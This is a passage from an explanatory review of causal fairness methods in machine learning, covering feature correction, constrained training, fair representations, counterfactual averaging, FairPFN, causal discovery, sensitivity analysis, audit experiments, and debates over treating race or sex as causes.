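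A developer can easily get β wrong. If half of all applicants are from abroad, and 80 percent of them have foreign names compared with 20 percent of the others, then people with foreign names have ratings 4 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 7 points lower on average. If the developer added back all 7 points, a foreign name would raise an applicant's score by 3. To estimate β correctly, the developer has to compare people with different names but the same origin, and assume that nothing else affects both names and ratings.

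Kilbertus and colleagues derive a similar correction for unresolved discrimination, but it works only if the predictor can use A. If the 5 points are unfair too, the program needs to know who is from abroad to add them back. Without that information, the general solution is to drop the interview rating, which also discards whatever it legitimately shows about language skills.

If the proxy's influence on X is linear and β is correct, the method guarantees no proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments, so they do not report how much accuracy the method loses.

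### Correcting the features

Cancelling a proxy discards all the information it carries. That is harmless for a name, but a biased manager's rating also contains information about how well someone works. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) proposes correcting such a feature instead, by replacing it with the value it would have had if A had been set to a baseline along the unfair causal paths only.

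The pay example used these equations, where A is 1 for women, M is the rating, L is the grade and Y is pay in thousands of dollars:

- M = 3 − 0.5A
- L = 1 + 0.6M − 0.4A
- Y = 20 + 2M + 10L − 3A

The critics objected to the −0.5 and the −3 but accepted the −0.4. Take a woman with a rating of 3 and a grade of 3. The equations predict a rating of 2.5 for an average woman, so hers is 0.5 higher. They predict a grade of 2.4 for a woman with her rating, so her grade is 0.6 higher. We keep these two personal differences, remove the unfair terms and recompute:

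| | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Grade | 3 | 1 + 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.3 |
| Predicted pay | $53,000 | $60,000 |

The $7,000 correction equals the path-specific effect calculated earlier for the same routes. It is the same for every woman because the equations are linear. If they were nonlinear, the program would have to draw plausible values of each person's background factors, compute corrected features for each draw and average the resulting predictions.

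Chiappa and Isaac give a general rule for which features to correct. The predictor can use a feature unchanged if A does not influence it or influences it only in fair ways. It needs corrected versions of all other features.

If the causal model is right, each person gets the prediction they would have received with A at the baseline along the unfair routes. To compute it, the developer needs the model's equations, each person's group, and a judgement about whether each route is fair. How much accuracy is lost depends on what counts as accurate. Measured against the firm's actual pay, the corrected predictions are $7,000 too high for every woman, but that difference is the bias the critics wanted to remove.

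Some corrected values are hard to act on. If a university considers the effect of sex on admission through department choice unfair, the rule replaces each woman's department with the one she would have chosen as a man. A department cannot admit someone who applied elsewhere, so the corrected prediction may be more useful for measuring unfairness than for making the decision.

Plečko and Bareinboim adapt data with **optimal transport**, which turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. For a single numerical feature, this usually means keeping each person's rank. A woman whose rating exceeds 84 percent of women's ratings gets the rating that exceeds 84 percent of men's. Suppose women's ratings follow a bell curve with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and men's follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A woman with a rating of 3 then moves to 4,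 whereas adding the average difference would move her only to 3.5.

Matching ranks does not require a linear equation, but like Silva's example of standardised scores, it depends on the untestable assumption that people would hold the same rank in the other group.

### Constraining the training

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, impose fairness while the program is learning. Ordinary training often looks for the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Nabi and Shpitser look for the most likely parameters among those that keep the unfair path-specific effect within chosen limits:

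maximise the likelihood of the data, subject to ε₁ ≤ unfair effect ≤ ε₂

They describe the result as a model of a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one.

"Fair Inference on Outcomes" uses the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, while limiting the effect of race along unfair causal routes. The paper treats the route from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct route as unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct route multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. The constrained model had to keep this figure between 0.95 and 1.05.

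| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Constrained | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, less than half the drop from leaving race out. But it did not address the path through prior convictions, which Chiappa and Isaac suspect reflects uneven policing.

A constraint can also shift unfair influence onto a permitted route. Suppose half of a firm's employees are women, their ratings average one point lower than men's, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 overall. Each rating point adds $2,000 to pay, and women earn $4,000 less than men with the same rating. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear model like this one, forcing the direct effect to zero is the same as dropping sex from the regression. The best-fitting formula then adds $3,000 per rating point, because it also uses a low rating as evidence that an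 employee is a woman. The model's direct effect is zero, but it predicts an average pay gap of $3,000, when ratings account for only $2,000. Chiappa and Gillam object more generally that constraining a model's parameters distorts its description of how the data arose.

Predicting for new people is also difficult because they come from the real world, where their features already contain the unfair influence. Nabi and Shpitser ignore the affected features and average over the values those features might have had in the fair world. In the pay example, all women of the same age would get the same prediction, whatever their ratings and grades. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable. Chiappa and Gillam's correction avoids much of this loss, but only by assuming that the equations separate each person's own contribution from the influence of A, whereas Nabi and Shpitser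 need only the average effect to be identifiable.

If a hidden factor makes the effect non-identifiable, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the factor, finding bounds on the effect, or constraining a larger effect that includes the unfair routes. The last option works only if the effects along those routes have the same sign, since opposite effects could cancel. They would rather have no correction for now than an improper one that leaves discrimination in place. Later work, including *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), builds on the same kind of constraint.

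### Learning features without group information

Many developers have no causal graph. A popular method that doesn't need one is **fair representation learning**, which trains a neural network to summarise its inputs in a form that contains no information about A. Developers often train a second network to predict A from the summary, and train the first to make those predictions fail. If the summary contains no information about A, predictions based on it satisfy demographic parity.

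Fair representation learning does not require a causal graph, but Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, show that using the method to improve accuracy involves a hidden causal assumption. When a program diagnoses skin lesions from photographs, for example, some features of a photograph come from the disease and others, such as skin pigmentation, are related to race. Jones and colleagues call the data unbiased if the race features do not help predict the recorded diagnosis once we know the disease features.

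Their argument has three steps:

1. An ordinary program learns to use the race features only if they help predict diagnoses in the training data. Removing them therefore achieves something only if the training data are biased.
2. Removing them loses no useful information only if they do not help predict diagnoses in the test data. The test data must therefore be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, both conditions cannot hold.

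Most tests of these methods randomly split one data set into training and test data, so they should not be expected to show improved accuracy. The proof assumes that an ordinary program learns to ignore irrelevant features, but real programs do this only approximately.

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 models on five sets of medical images. When they split the original data at random, fair representations left accuracy about the same or reduced it. They also created biased training data in three ways and tested the models on the original images, which they treated as unbiased:

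| Bias in one group's training data | Did fair representations help? |
|---|---|
| Corrupted images, so the disease looks different | Yes, for the disadvantaged group, if group membership was easy to detect from the images |
| Missing cases, so the disease has a different frequency | Little or no benefit |
| Wrong labels, so doctors appear to diagnose differently | Little or no benefit |

Where group membership was hard to detect, fair representations substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore needs to know how the training data became biased and whether that bias will be absent when the program is used. Someone who wants demographic parity for its own sake can still use the method and accept the lower accuracy.

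### Averaging over groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, leave training alone and change only the finished predictions. Their method, Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, needs a model f that takes A as an input. It runs the model twice, once with each value of A, and averages the results:

f̂(x) = ½ f(x, 0) + ½ f(x, 1)

A lender could do this with a credit model bought from another company, without retraining it or knowing the applicant's group. Two applicants whose files differ only in A always get the same prediction.

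Despite its name, the method relies on attribute flipping and does not compute counterfactuals in the causal sense, as Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge. Any influence of A through income, education or employment therefore remains. They prove that the predictions are independent of A only if the features are also independent of A, in which case there are no proxies or mediators.

They tested it with three kinds of model on three data sets. These are some of the results:

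| Data and model | Gap in approval rates, before → after (points) | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.7 → 11.6 | 84.6% → 84.3% |
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 → 18.4 | 84.1% → 84.5% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 23.6 → 16.3 | 66.6% → 66.5% |
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 18.2 → 14.1 | 66.2% → 65.6% |

"Approval" here means a positive prediction, which for COMPAS is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. Averaging lowered accuracy by at most 0.63 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.5 stated in the abstract. But most of the gap remained in all four cases. The averaged predictor does not use A, so the remaining gap came entirely through other features.

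Arévalo and Oliva also claim that the gap in equalized odds after averaging is at most half the average change in the original prediction when A is flipped. This cannot be right in general. Suppose biased interviewers give high ratings to 60 percent of good candidates in group 0 but only 40 percent in group 1, and a program accepts exactly those candidates who are rated highly. Flipping A in a candidate's file never changes the decision, so the claimed limit is zero, yet the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. In their proof, Arévalo and Oliva confuse a difference between people in two groups with a difference between two versions of one person's file.

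Averaging can even make a fair predictor unfair. At the music school, a model that knew each student's sex could correct the biased first test score X by predicting X − A. Averaging this over both values of A (1 for men and −1 for women) gives

½ (X − 1) + ½ (X + 1) = X

The averaged prediction is the biased test score. A man and a woman of average aptitude get predictions of 1 and −1 instead of 0 each, a gap twice as large as that of the program trained without sex as an input. The method is therefore safe only if the model's use of A is the problem, and determining whether it is requires some causal knowledge.

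### A network trained on invented causal models

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to remove A's indirect influence as well, still without asking the user for a graph. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, but it works on tables of data. Robertson and colleagues trained it on about 1.5 million randomly generated structural causal models, which took about three days on a single graphics card. Each training example had four steps:

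1. Generate a random causal model in which A has two values and no causes.
2. Use it to produce a table of A, features and outcomes.
3. Cut every arrow leaving A and compute the outcomes again, with the same background factors.
4. Show the network the original table and train it to predict the outcomes from step 3.

The developers know the fair outcomes because they invented the causal models. A user with real data supplies a table and specifies which column is A. The network then makes predictions without further training, in effect averaging over the causal models that could have produced the table.

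However, no method can avoid the causal hierarchy theorem. If several causal models explain a table equally well, the network's answer depends on how common each kind of model was in its training. The network still relies on causal assumptions, but Robertson and colleagues built them into the invented models, so the user does not have to supply them.

The assumption that A has no causes excludes spurious effects, so at the level of averages, removing the effect of A is the same as achieving demographic parity. Robertson and colleagues found that when something else in the data did influence A, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. FairPFN is also meant to remove the whole effect of A, so a university could not set it to allow the part that passes through department choice.

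FairPFN was tested on 600 artificial data sets from six types of causal model. The comparison methods included an ordinary classifier, random guessing, a standard method for enforcing statistical fairness, Kusner and colleagues' method with the true causal quantities supplied, and the averaging over A that Arévalo and Oliva later proposed. On 40 percent of the data sets, no other method beat FairPFN on accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other. Its average rank for removing the effect of A was 1.88 among the four methods without causal information, and 3.0 among all seven. Averaging did better than FairPFN where A affected the outcome only directly. FairPFN's largest errors mostly came from data sets with fewer than 250 rows.

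On the law school and Adult data, with race as the protected attribute, FairPFN reduced the average effect of race on predictions to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robertson and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the ordinary classifier's. Changing an individual law student's race altered the prediction by less than 0.05. For Adult, the main text gives the largest individual change as 0.2, but a figure caption gives it as 0.75. On the law school data, FairPFN's predictions were more strongly related to sex than the ordinary classifier's, because FairPFN removes only the effect of the attribute the user names.

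To calculate these effects in real data, Robertson and colleagues had to draw a causal graph for each data set and fit equations to it. For the law school data, they added two arrows to Kusner and colleagues' graph, one from college grades to LSAT scores and one from LSAT scores to first-year grades. A user can run FairPFN without a graph but needs one to check whether the model has removed the effect of race.

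## How can the causal assumptions be checked?

Two people checking FairPFN's predictions might draw different causal graphs, and reversing a single arrow can change whether a process counts as fair.

Suppose an employer hires 60 percent of applicants with a degree and 20 percent of those without, whatever their religion. Thirty percent of one religious group have degrees, compared with 60 percent of other applicants. The employer therefore hires 32 percent of the group and 44 percent of the others. Two graphs could explain this gap of 12 percentage points:

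- religion → education → hiring
- religion ← education → hiring

In the first graph, religious communities influence whether their members study, so education is a mediator. The whole gap is an effect of religion, and the employer violates counterfactual fairness. In the second graph, studying changes people's beliefs, so education is a confounder. Religion has no effect on hiring, and the employer satisfies counterfactual fairness.

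Chiappa and Isaac drew their hiring example the second way, but both are plausible. Religion can also change. In the US General Social Survey, about 20 to 40 percent of respondents changed their reported religion at least once over four years.

### What data can refute

Neither graph has an arrow from religion to hiring, so both imply that the employer hires equally educated people at the same rate in every religious group. If the records showed otherwise, both graphs would be wrong. Graphs with hidden factors sometimes have testable consequences too, such as the instrumental-variable inequalities that Bhadane and colleagues applied to the Berkeley admissions data.

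However, no table of religion, education and hiring can distinguish between the two graphs. If A is religion, E is education and Y is hiring, the first graph factors the joint probability as P(A) · P(E | A) · P(Y | E) and the second as P(E) · P(A | E) · P(Y | E). These products are always equal, because P(A) · P(E | A) and P(E) · P(A | E) both equal P(A, E), the probability of A and E together.

If a foundation awarded scholarships by lottery and the winners became less religious than the losers, we could conclude that education affects religion, at least for those people. Religion might still affect education at an earlier age, in which case the graph would need two variables for religion.

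The equations behind counterfactuals are harder to check. The equation for the music school's first test is X = A + U. If aptitude (U) follows the same bell curve around 0 for men (A = 1) and women (A = −1), this equation implies that women's scores have the same distribution as men's, shifted down by 2, which is testable. The residuals in Rosenblatt and Witter's law school study failed a test of this kind. But if the equation for women were X = −1 − U instead, the distribution of scores would be the same, because a bell curve around 0 is symmetric, and so would the results of any experiment that set A.

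| | X = A + U for everyone | X = −1 − U for women |
|---|---|---|
| A man's score | 2 | 2 |
| His score had he been a woman | 0 | −2 |
| His prediction from X − A | 1 | 1 |
| His prediction had he been a woman | 1 | −1 |

The predictor X − A is counterfactually fair under one set of equations but not the other. The second set is absurd as an account of aptitude because it gives the most able women the lowest scores. We reject it because of what we believe about tests, since nothing in these scores rules it out.

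### Résumé experiments

An experimenter can sometimes create the comparison that observational data lack. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with almost 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back for 9.65 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names.

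Random assignment removes every arrow into the name. In real applications, names and qualifications may share causes, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up. In the experiment they can't, apart from chance, so the difference in callbacks is an effect of the name. (Whether that makes it an effect of race is a separate question.)

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used a much larger experiment to compare individual companies. The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. On average, a distinctively Black name made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact an applicant. The 20 percent of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by Black applicants. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants,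 using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly identified companies to 5 percent.

The study found no significant average difference between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Bickel and colleagues used invented departments to warn about this kind of cancellation, which only a study with many applications per company can detect.

These experiments measure one arrow in the causal graph, at one stage of hiring. An employer who contacts applicants from every group at the same rate could still discriminate at the interview or in setting pay. And because the experimenters wrote the résumés, the results don't show whether discrimination in schools or earlier jobs affects the résumés that real applicants send.

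### Changing a program's inputs

Programs are easier to audit than employers in one respect, because an auditor with access to a program can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the answers. An employer would notice the duplicate, so researchers have to compare averages across many applications. If a program's answers vary at random, as they often do with language models, the auditor can submit each version many times.

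In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences could change someone's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Earlier work had suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate removed the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the request, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Despite such instructions, differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The two studies disagree about Black men, so an auditor should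 probably test the exact model and instructions that an employer uses, and repeat the test when either changes.

An auditor can alter any input this way, not just the name. These tests show every arrow into the program's output and how strong it is, without any assumptions about hidden factors, but they don't show the arrows further back. Suppose an auditor edits files and confirms that a court's risk program adds 4 points for each prior arrest. If heavier policing has added half an arrest to the average black defendant's record, the route from race through arrests to the score adds 2 points. If it has added a tenth of an arrest, the route adds 0.4 points. Editing files gives the same results in both cases, so the auditor needs evidence about policing to tell which is true.

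### Learning the graph from data

**Causal discovery** algorithms try to infer the arrows from the data. One of the oldest is called PC, after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or after controlling for some of the others.
3. Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If they were independent without controlling for that neighbour, it is a collider, so point both lines at it.
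4. Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a cycle or another collider.

In the hiring example, PC would remove the line between religion and hiring because the two are independent among equally educated people. It would then rule out education as a collider and return "religion — education — hiring" without any arrows. Three graphs fit this output. Time order excludes the one in which hiring affects education, leaving the two we started with.

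Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) looks for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for each extra arrow. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes. PC, GES and FCI all rely on some version of faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel exactly.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran these three algorithms on the Adult income data in *Causal Humility*. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes, including through marital status and working hours. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no route from race to income. FCI found only one fully directed route to income, which started from marital status.

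An analyst who ran only GES might report that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues point out that this claim is much stronger than the result, which is only that one algorithm found no route from race to income using these variables. The Adult dataset has no columns for discrimination, inherited wealth or access to good schools. FCI's result is the least informative of the three but probably the easiest to defend, because FCI, unlike PC and GES, does not assume that no unrecorded factor affects two of the recorded variables.

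### Asking a language model for the graph

Language models can suggest graphs using what they have learned about the variables, even without any data. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of asking GPT-4o mini for a graph. GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024 that is far behind current ones. It received the names and descriptions of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. The reference graph, from earlier research, has 19 arrows.

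In the reference graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. Nagesh and colleagues fitted equations to 100 rows of data simulated from that graph and estimated an effect of −0.572, with a 95 percent interval from −0.695 to −0.440. They then repeated the calculation with each graph from the language model and checked whether the estimated effect was still negative. They ran each method five times.

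| How they asked | Average number of wrong, missing or reversed arrows | Runs with the true route | Runs with the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of variables at a time | 17.8 | 1 | 1 |
| One variable at a time | 13.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Several whole graphs, then merge them | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |

The verdict was wrong in 12 of the 15 runs, and the method with the most accurate graphs never got it right. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows out of sex, so the estimated effect was zero. An auditor could easily mistake that for evidence of fairness. The whole effect depends on the arrow from sex to brain volume, but that is only one of 19 arrows, so missing it barely affects the graph's overall accuracy.

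Part of the cause was the instruction, in the method's last step, to delete weakly justified arrows. In three runs the model then deleted every remaining arrow out of sex. When asked about one pair of variables at a time, the model made the opposite mistake. In four runs it added a direct arrow from sex to the test score, and in one of those the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

Algorithms that used the data did little better. Of the four that Nagesh and colleagues tried, only GES gave the correct verdict, and only by accident. It found nine routes from sex to the test score. The sizes of the effects along these routes added up to about seven times the true effect, but the effects mostly cancelled each other out.

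This was one route in one simulated data set, and a stronger model might well do better. But anyone who takes a graph from an algorithm or a language model should check the routes that the fairness question depends on, even if average accuracy is high.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Even if an analyst makes the right assumptions about the recorded variables, an unrecorded one may account for the result. The analyst can often work out how strong its influence would have to be. In the 2018 census data, Plečko and Bareinboim estimated that $9,980 of the annual pay gap between men and women was direct. Suppose this amount is really explained by an unrecorded qualification that adds the same amount to anyone's pay. If the qualification is worth $20,000 a year, it would have to be about 50 percentage points more common among men than among women with the same recorded characteristics.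 If it is worth $5,000, it could not explain the full $9,980 even if every man had it and no woman did.

In **sensitivity analysis**, the analyst assumes a certain amount of hidden confounding, recalculates the result, and increases the amount until the conclusion changes. An expert then judges whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the method back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

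They applied the idea to the law school data. In their graph, race affects both college grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. Their predictor, like one of Kusner and colleagues', uses only the residuals of the grades and scores. They then supposed that a hidden factor linked the two residuals, with correlation p. For each value of p, they:

1. fitted the equations again, with the residuals correlated by that amount;
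2. used the new equations to work out the grades and scores each student would have had if they had belonged to another racial group;
3. gave these to the original predictor and averaged the squared changes in its predictions.

If the original graph is right, the average is zero. As p moved away from zero, the measured unfairness jumped, then rose slowly when p was between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the model caused the jump and numerical problems caused the final climb. At every value of p, the measured unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. A second test, on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, gave a similar result.

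These results are less reassuring than they look. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured something else, namely how far the predictions were from those of the fair predictor. The kind of confounding they tested may also be too mild. Let G be college grades and L the LSAT score, and suppose the true equations are linear:

- G = aA + u
- L = bA + cG + v, where v = ku + w

The hidden factor links u and v, and k measures the strength of the link. Since u = G − aA, we can rewrite the second equation as

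L = (b − ka)A + (c + k)G + w

An analyst who doesn't know about the hidden factor misestimates the effects of both A and G, but the residual is w, which A does not influence. A predictor that uses u and w is therefore counterfactually fair no matter how large k is. In this study, any unfairness must have come from nonlinear terms or imperfect fitting. A factor linked to race would be a harder test. The wrong coefficients still matter to anyone who wants to separate the direct effect of race on LSAT scores from its effect through grades.

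In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow for hidden factors linked to the protected attribute. They calculate the highest and lowest possible values of the direct, indirect and spurious effects if hidden confounding stays within a limit, Γ. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When Γ is 2 and a group makes up half of the people with the same recorded confounders, a hidden trait can be up to a third more or less common in the group than among all those people.

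They also train predictors to keep these worst-case values small. In one test, they compared three predictors on artificial data with a hidden factor that affected the direct route, and averaged the figures over five runs.

| Predictor | Range for the direct effect | Range for the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained to be fair, assuming nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
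| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Training that ignored the hidden factor left a direct effect of about 0.05, and worst-case training almost removed it. But the middle predictor's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, so five runs are too few to say exactly how much the method helped. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted sentences of similar length for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so this test can't confirm that the bounds were right.

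Someone also has to choose Γ, and one reasonable way is to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones, for example by asking whether anything missing from the data is likely to matter more than age does.

Sensitivity analysis usually varies only one assumption at a time. When Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden factor of increasing strength to their analysis of the German Credit data, the lower limit of their estimated harm rate never fell below 17.2 percent, well above their 5 percent compliance threshold. In their simulation, however, leaving one arrow out of the graph hid nearly all of the harm. A finding can therefore hold for every hidden factor the analyst tries and still depend entirely on whether the graph includes one arrow.

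### Statistical measures have hidden assumptions too

Ordinary fairness measures such as equalized odds also rely on untestable assumptions, though critics sometimes treat these as a problem for causal methods alone. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses causal graphs to examine how much such measures depend on the quality of the data. Two of the three problems it considers are familiar from the COMPAS and lending examples: the recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one, and the data may cover only some people.

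The third is that the institution's other policies may affect the outcome. Suppose a bank approves loans with one model and sets interest rates with an older one, which charges group 1 more. Of every 100 borrowers in group 1, 70 repay, but 80 would have repaid at the rates charged to group 0. A new approval model trained on these records predicts a higher risk of default for group 1 and refuses more of its members. Equalized odds and predictive parity are calculated from the recorded repayments, so they don't separate the borrowers' own risk from the effect of the bank's higher rates.

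Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 data sets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Every one had at least one of the three problems, and about 60 percent had all three. They then calculated how far each fairness measure could be from its true value for a given amount of bias. Realistic amounts of bias often produced ranges so wide that the measure was useless. Demographic parity was the most robust, and measures based on predictive parity were the most fragile. Errors in the recorded outcome have a larger effect on measures that depend more heavily on it.

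An auditor who avoids causal models therefore still assumes that the records are sound. A causal graph at least makes that assumption visible.

### Being roughly fair under several graphs

If experts cannot agree on a graph, a predictor that is exactly fair under all of their graphs may have to give everyone the same prediction. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can happen because each graph produces its own counterfactuals, and the predictor has to satisfy all of them.

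Suppose two experts agree that a test score X depends on group membership A, which is 0 or 1, and on ability U. The first believes that X = A + U, and the second that X = 3A + U. The developer considers predictors of the form Ŷ = wX + vA. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by w + v under the first expert's model and by 3w + v under the second's. Both changes are zero only if w and v are both zero, so the predictor has to ignore the score.

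Russell and colleagues therefore allow small differences. A predictor is approximately fair if changing someone's group changes their prediction by at most ε. If the model does not determine the counterfactual exactly, this has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the best choice is v = −2w. The prediction then changes by −w according to one expert and by +w according to the other, so the developer can give the score a weight of up to ε. This limit is lower when the experts disagree more. If the second expert had believed in 1.5A instead of 3A, the weight could have been four times as large.

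In practice, they train the predictor to minimise

prediction error + λ × (total unfairness under all the models)

where unfairness counts only the part of each change that exceeds ε. The developer tries different values of λ and keeps the smallest one that makes the predictor fair enough.

Their example is a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether students need a job, and a job leaves less time to study. Experts might disagree about whether race also affects study time in other ways, and about what is fair. Someone who believes strictly in merit may think hours of study should count in full, whatever influenced them. The university can include this view as another model, in which changing a student's race does not change their study time.

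A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models, and asked where the list would come from. The objection is fair, because if the true model is missing from the list, the method does not guarantee fairness under it, and including a far-fetched model can make the predictor nearly useless. The method is most helpful when a dispute has already narrowed to a few specific models, such as those proposed by two expert witnesses in a trial.

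### Limiting what institutions can claim

Two proposals from 2026 deal with the uncertainty that remains after all these checks. Kareem and Çeliktaş want lenders to commit to one graph by publishing it in advance and attaching a digital fingerprint of it to the record of each decision, so that a lender could not quietly switch to a more convenient graph after a complaint.

Zanna and colleagues worry more about people trusting a single graph too much. An analyst may find no route from race to income under one set of assumptions, but by the time the finding reaches managers or regulators, it may have become the claim that the system does not discriminate. Under their principle of *causal humility*, analysts must disclose any assumption or omission that could change the conclusion, and keep the conclusion open to challenge. "Unresolved" is a legitimate result, and institutions should match their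 claims and actions to the strength of the evidence.

To put this into practice, they propose a document called a Causal Card. It records the claim, the graphs that the analysts considered, their main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under the alternatives, and what the institution decided to do. Each claim is labelled stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The label belongs to the claim and not to the graph, which makes a difference even in the simple hiring example:

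| Claim | If religion affects education | If education affects religion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer treats equally educated applicants alike | true | true | stable |
| Religion affects who gets hired | true | false | unresolved |
| The employer's rule is counterfactually fair | false | true | unresolved |

The employer could rely on the first claim, at least until someone suggested a hidden factor like Kruskal's, but neither the employer nor its critics could rely on the other two.

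Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether managers or auditors would use the cards as intended, and they offer no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. A lender facing strong evidence of discrimination could exploit this by proposing a rival graph and asking for the finding to be relabelled "unresolved". Zanna and colleagues recognise that institutions may exaggerate or downplay uncertainty when it suits them. They also insist that failing to prove a system unfair does not make it fair, and that the risk of serious harm can justify precautions before the causal question is settled. A regulator could also require anyone who proposes an alternative graph to produce evidence for it, much as employers have had to do when they claim business necessity.

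## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Competing causal graphs of the same lender or employer usually all include an arrow that starts at race or sex. Some critics object to that arrow even if the evidence for the rest of the graph is strong. They doubt that "race caused this decision" has a precise meaning, or that it has the meaning a fairness calculation requires.

### No causation without manipulation

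The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He based this on how statisticians define an effect. If Y₁(u) is the outcome for patient u with a drug and Y₀(u) is the outcome without it, the drug's effect is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), the difference between two outcomes for the same patient. Holland thought that a person's race or sex could change only if the person became somebody else, so the same person could not have two outcomes to compare. For him, "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men.

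*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a related problem of timing. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, goes around New York made up as a white man. If race is a treatment that people receive at birth, Murphy's education, speech and humour all came after it. A researcher who controls for them removes part of the effect of race, but one who doesn't cannot isolate race from everything that followed.

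Some researchers accept Holland's rule and look for something else to change. In 2014, VanderWeele and Robinson suggested asking how large the health gap between Black and white Americans would be if both groups had the same family and neighbourhood circumstances. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) also favours manipulable causes, to focus on what people can do to correct a test.

Judea Pearl rejects the rule that a cause must be something people can manipulate. The moon causes tides, for example, though nobody can move it. In Pearl's account, X causes Y if Y "listens to" X, meaning that some mechanism makes Y respond to changes in X. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) lists Clark and Madelyn Glymour among those who agree that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it in practice. The Glymours wrote a 2014 commentary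 titled "Race and Sex Are Causes". The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused the difficulty of measuring an effect with the difficulty of defining one.

These replies defeat the rule as a general account of causation, but race is a harder case than the moon. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the test is whether a variable can change independently of a person's other properties. An ethics board would not let researchers make people smoke, but we understand what that experiment would involve. If moving someone to another group changed everything about them, we could not tell whether group membership causes an outcome or is only evidence of it.

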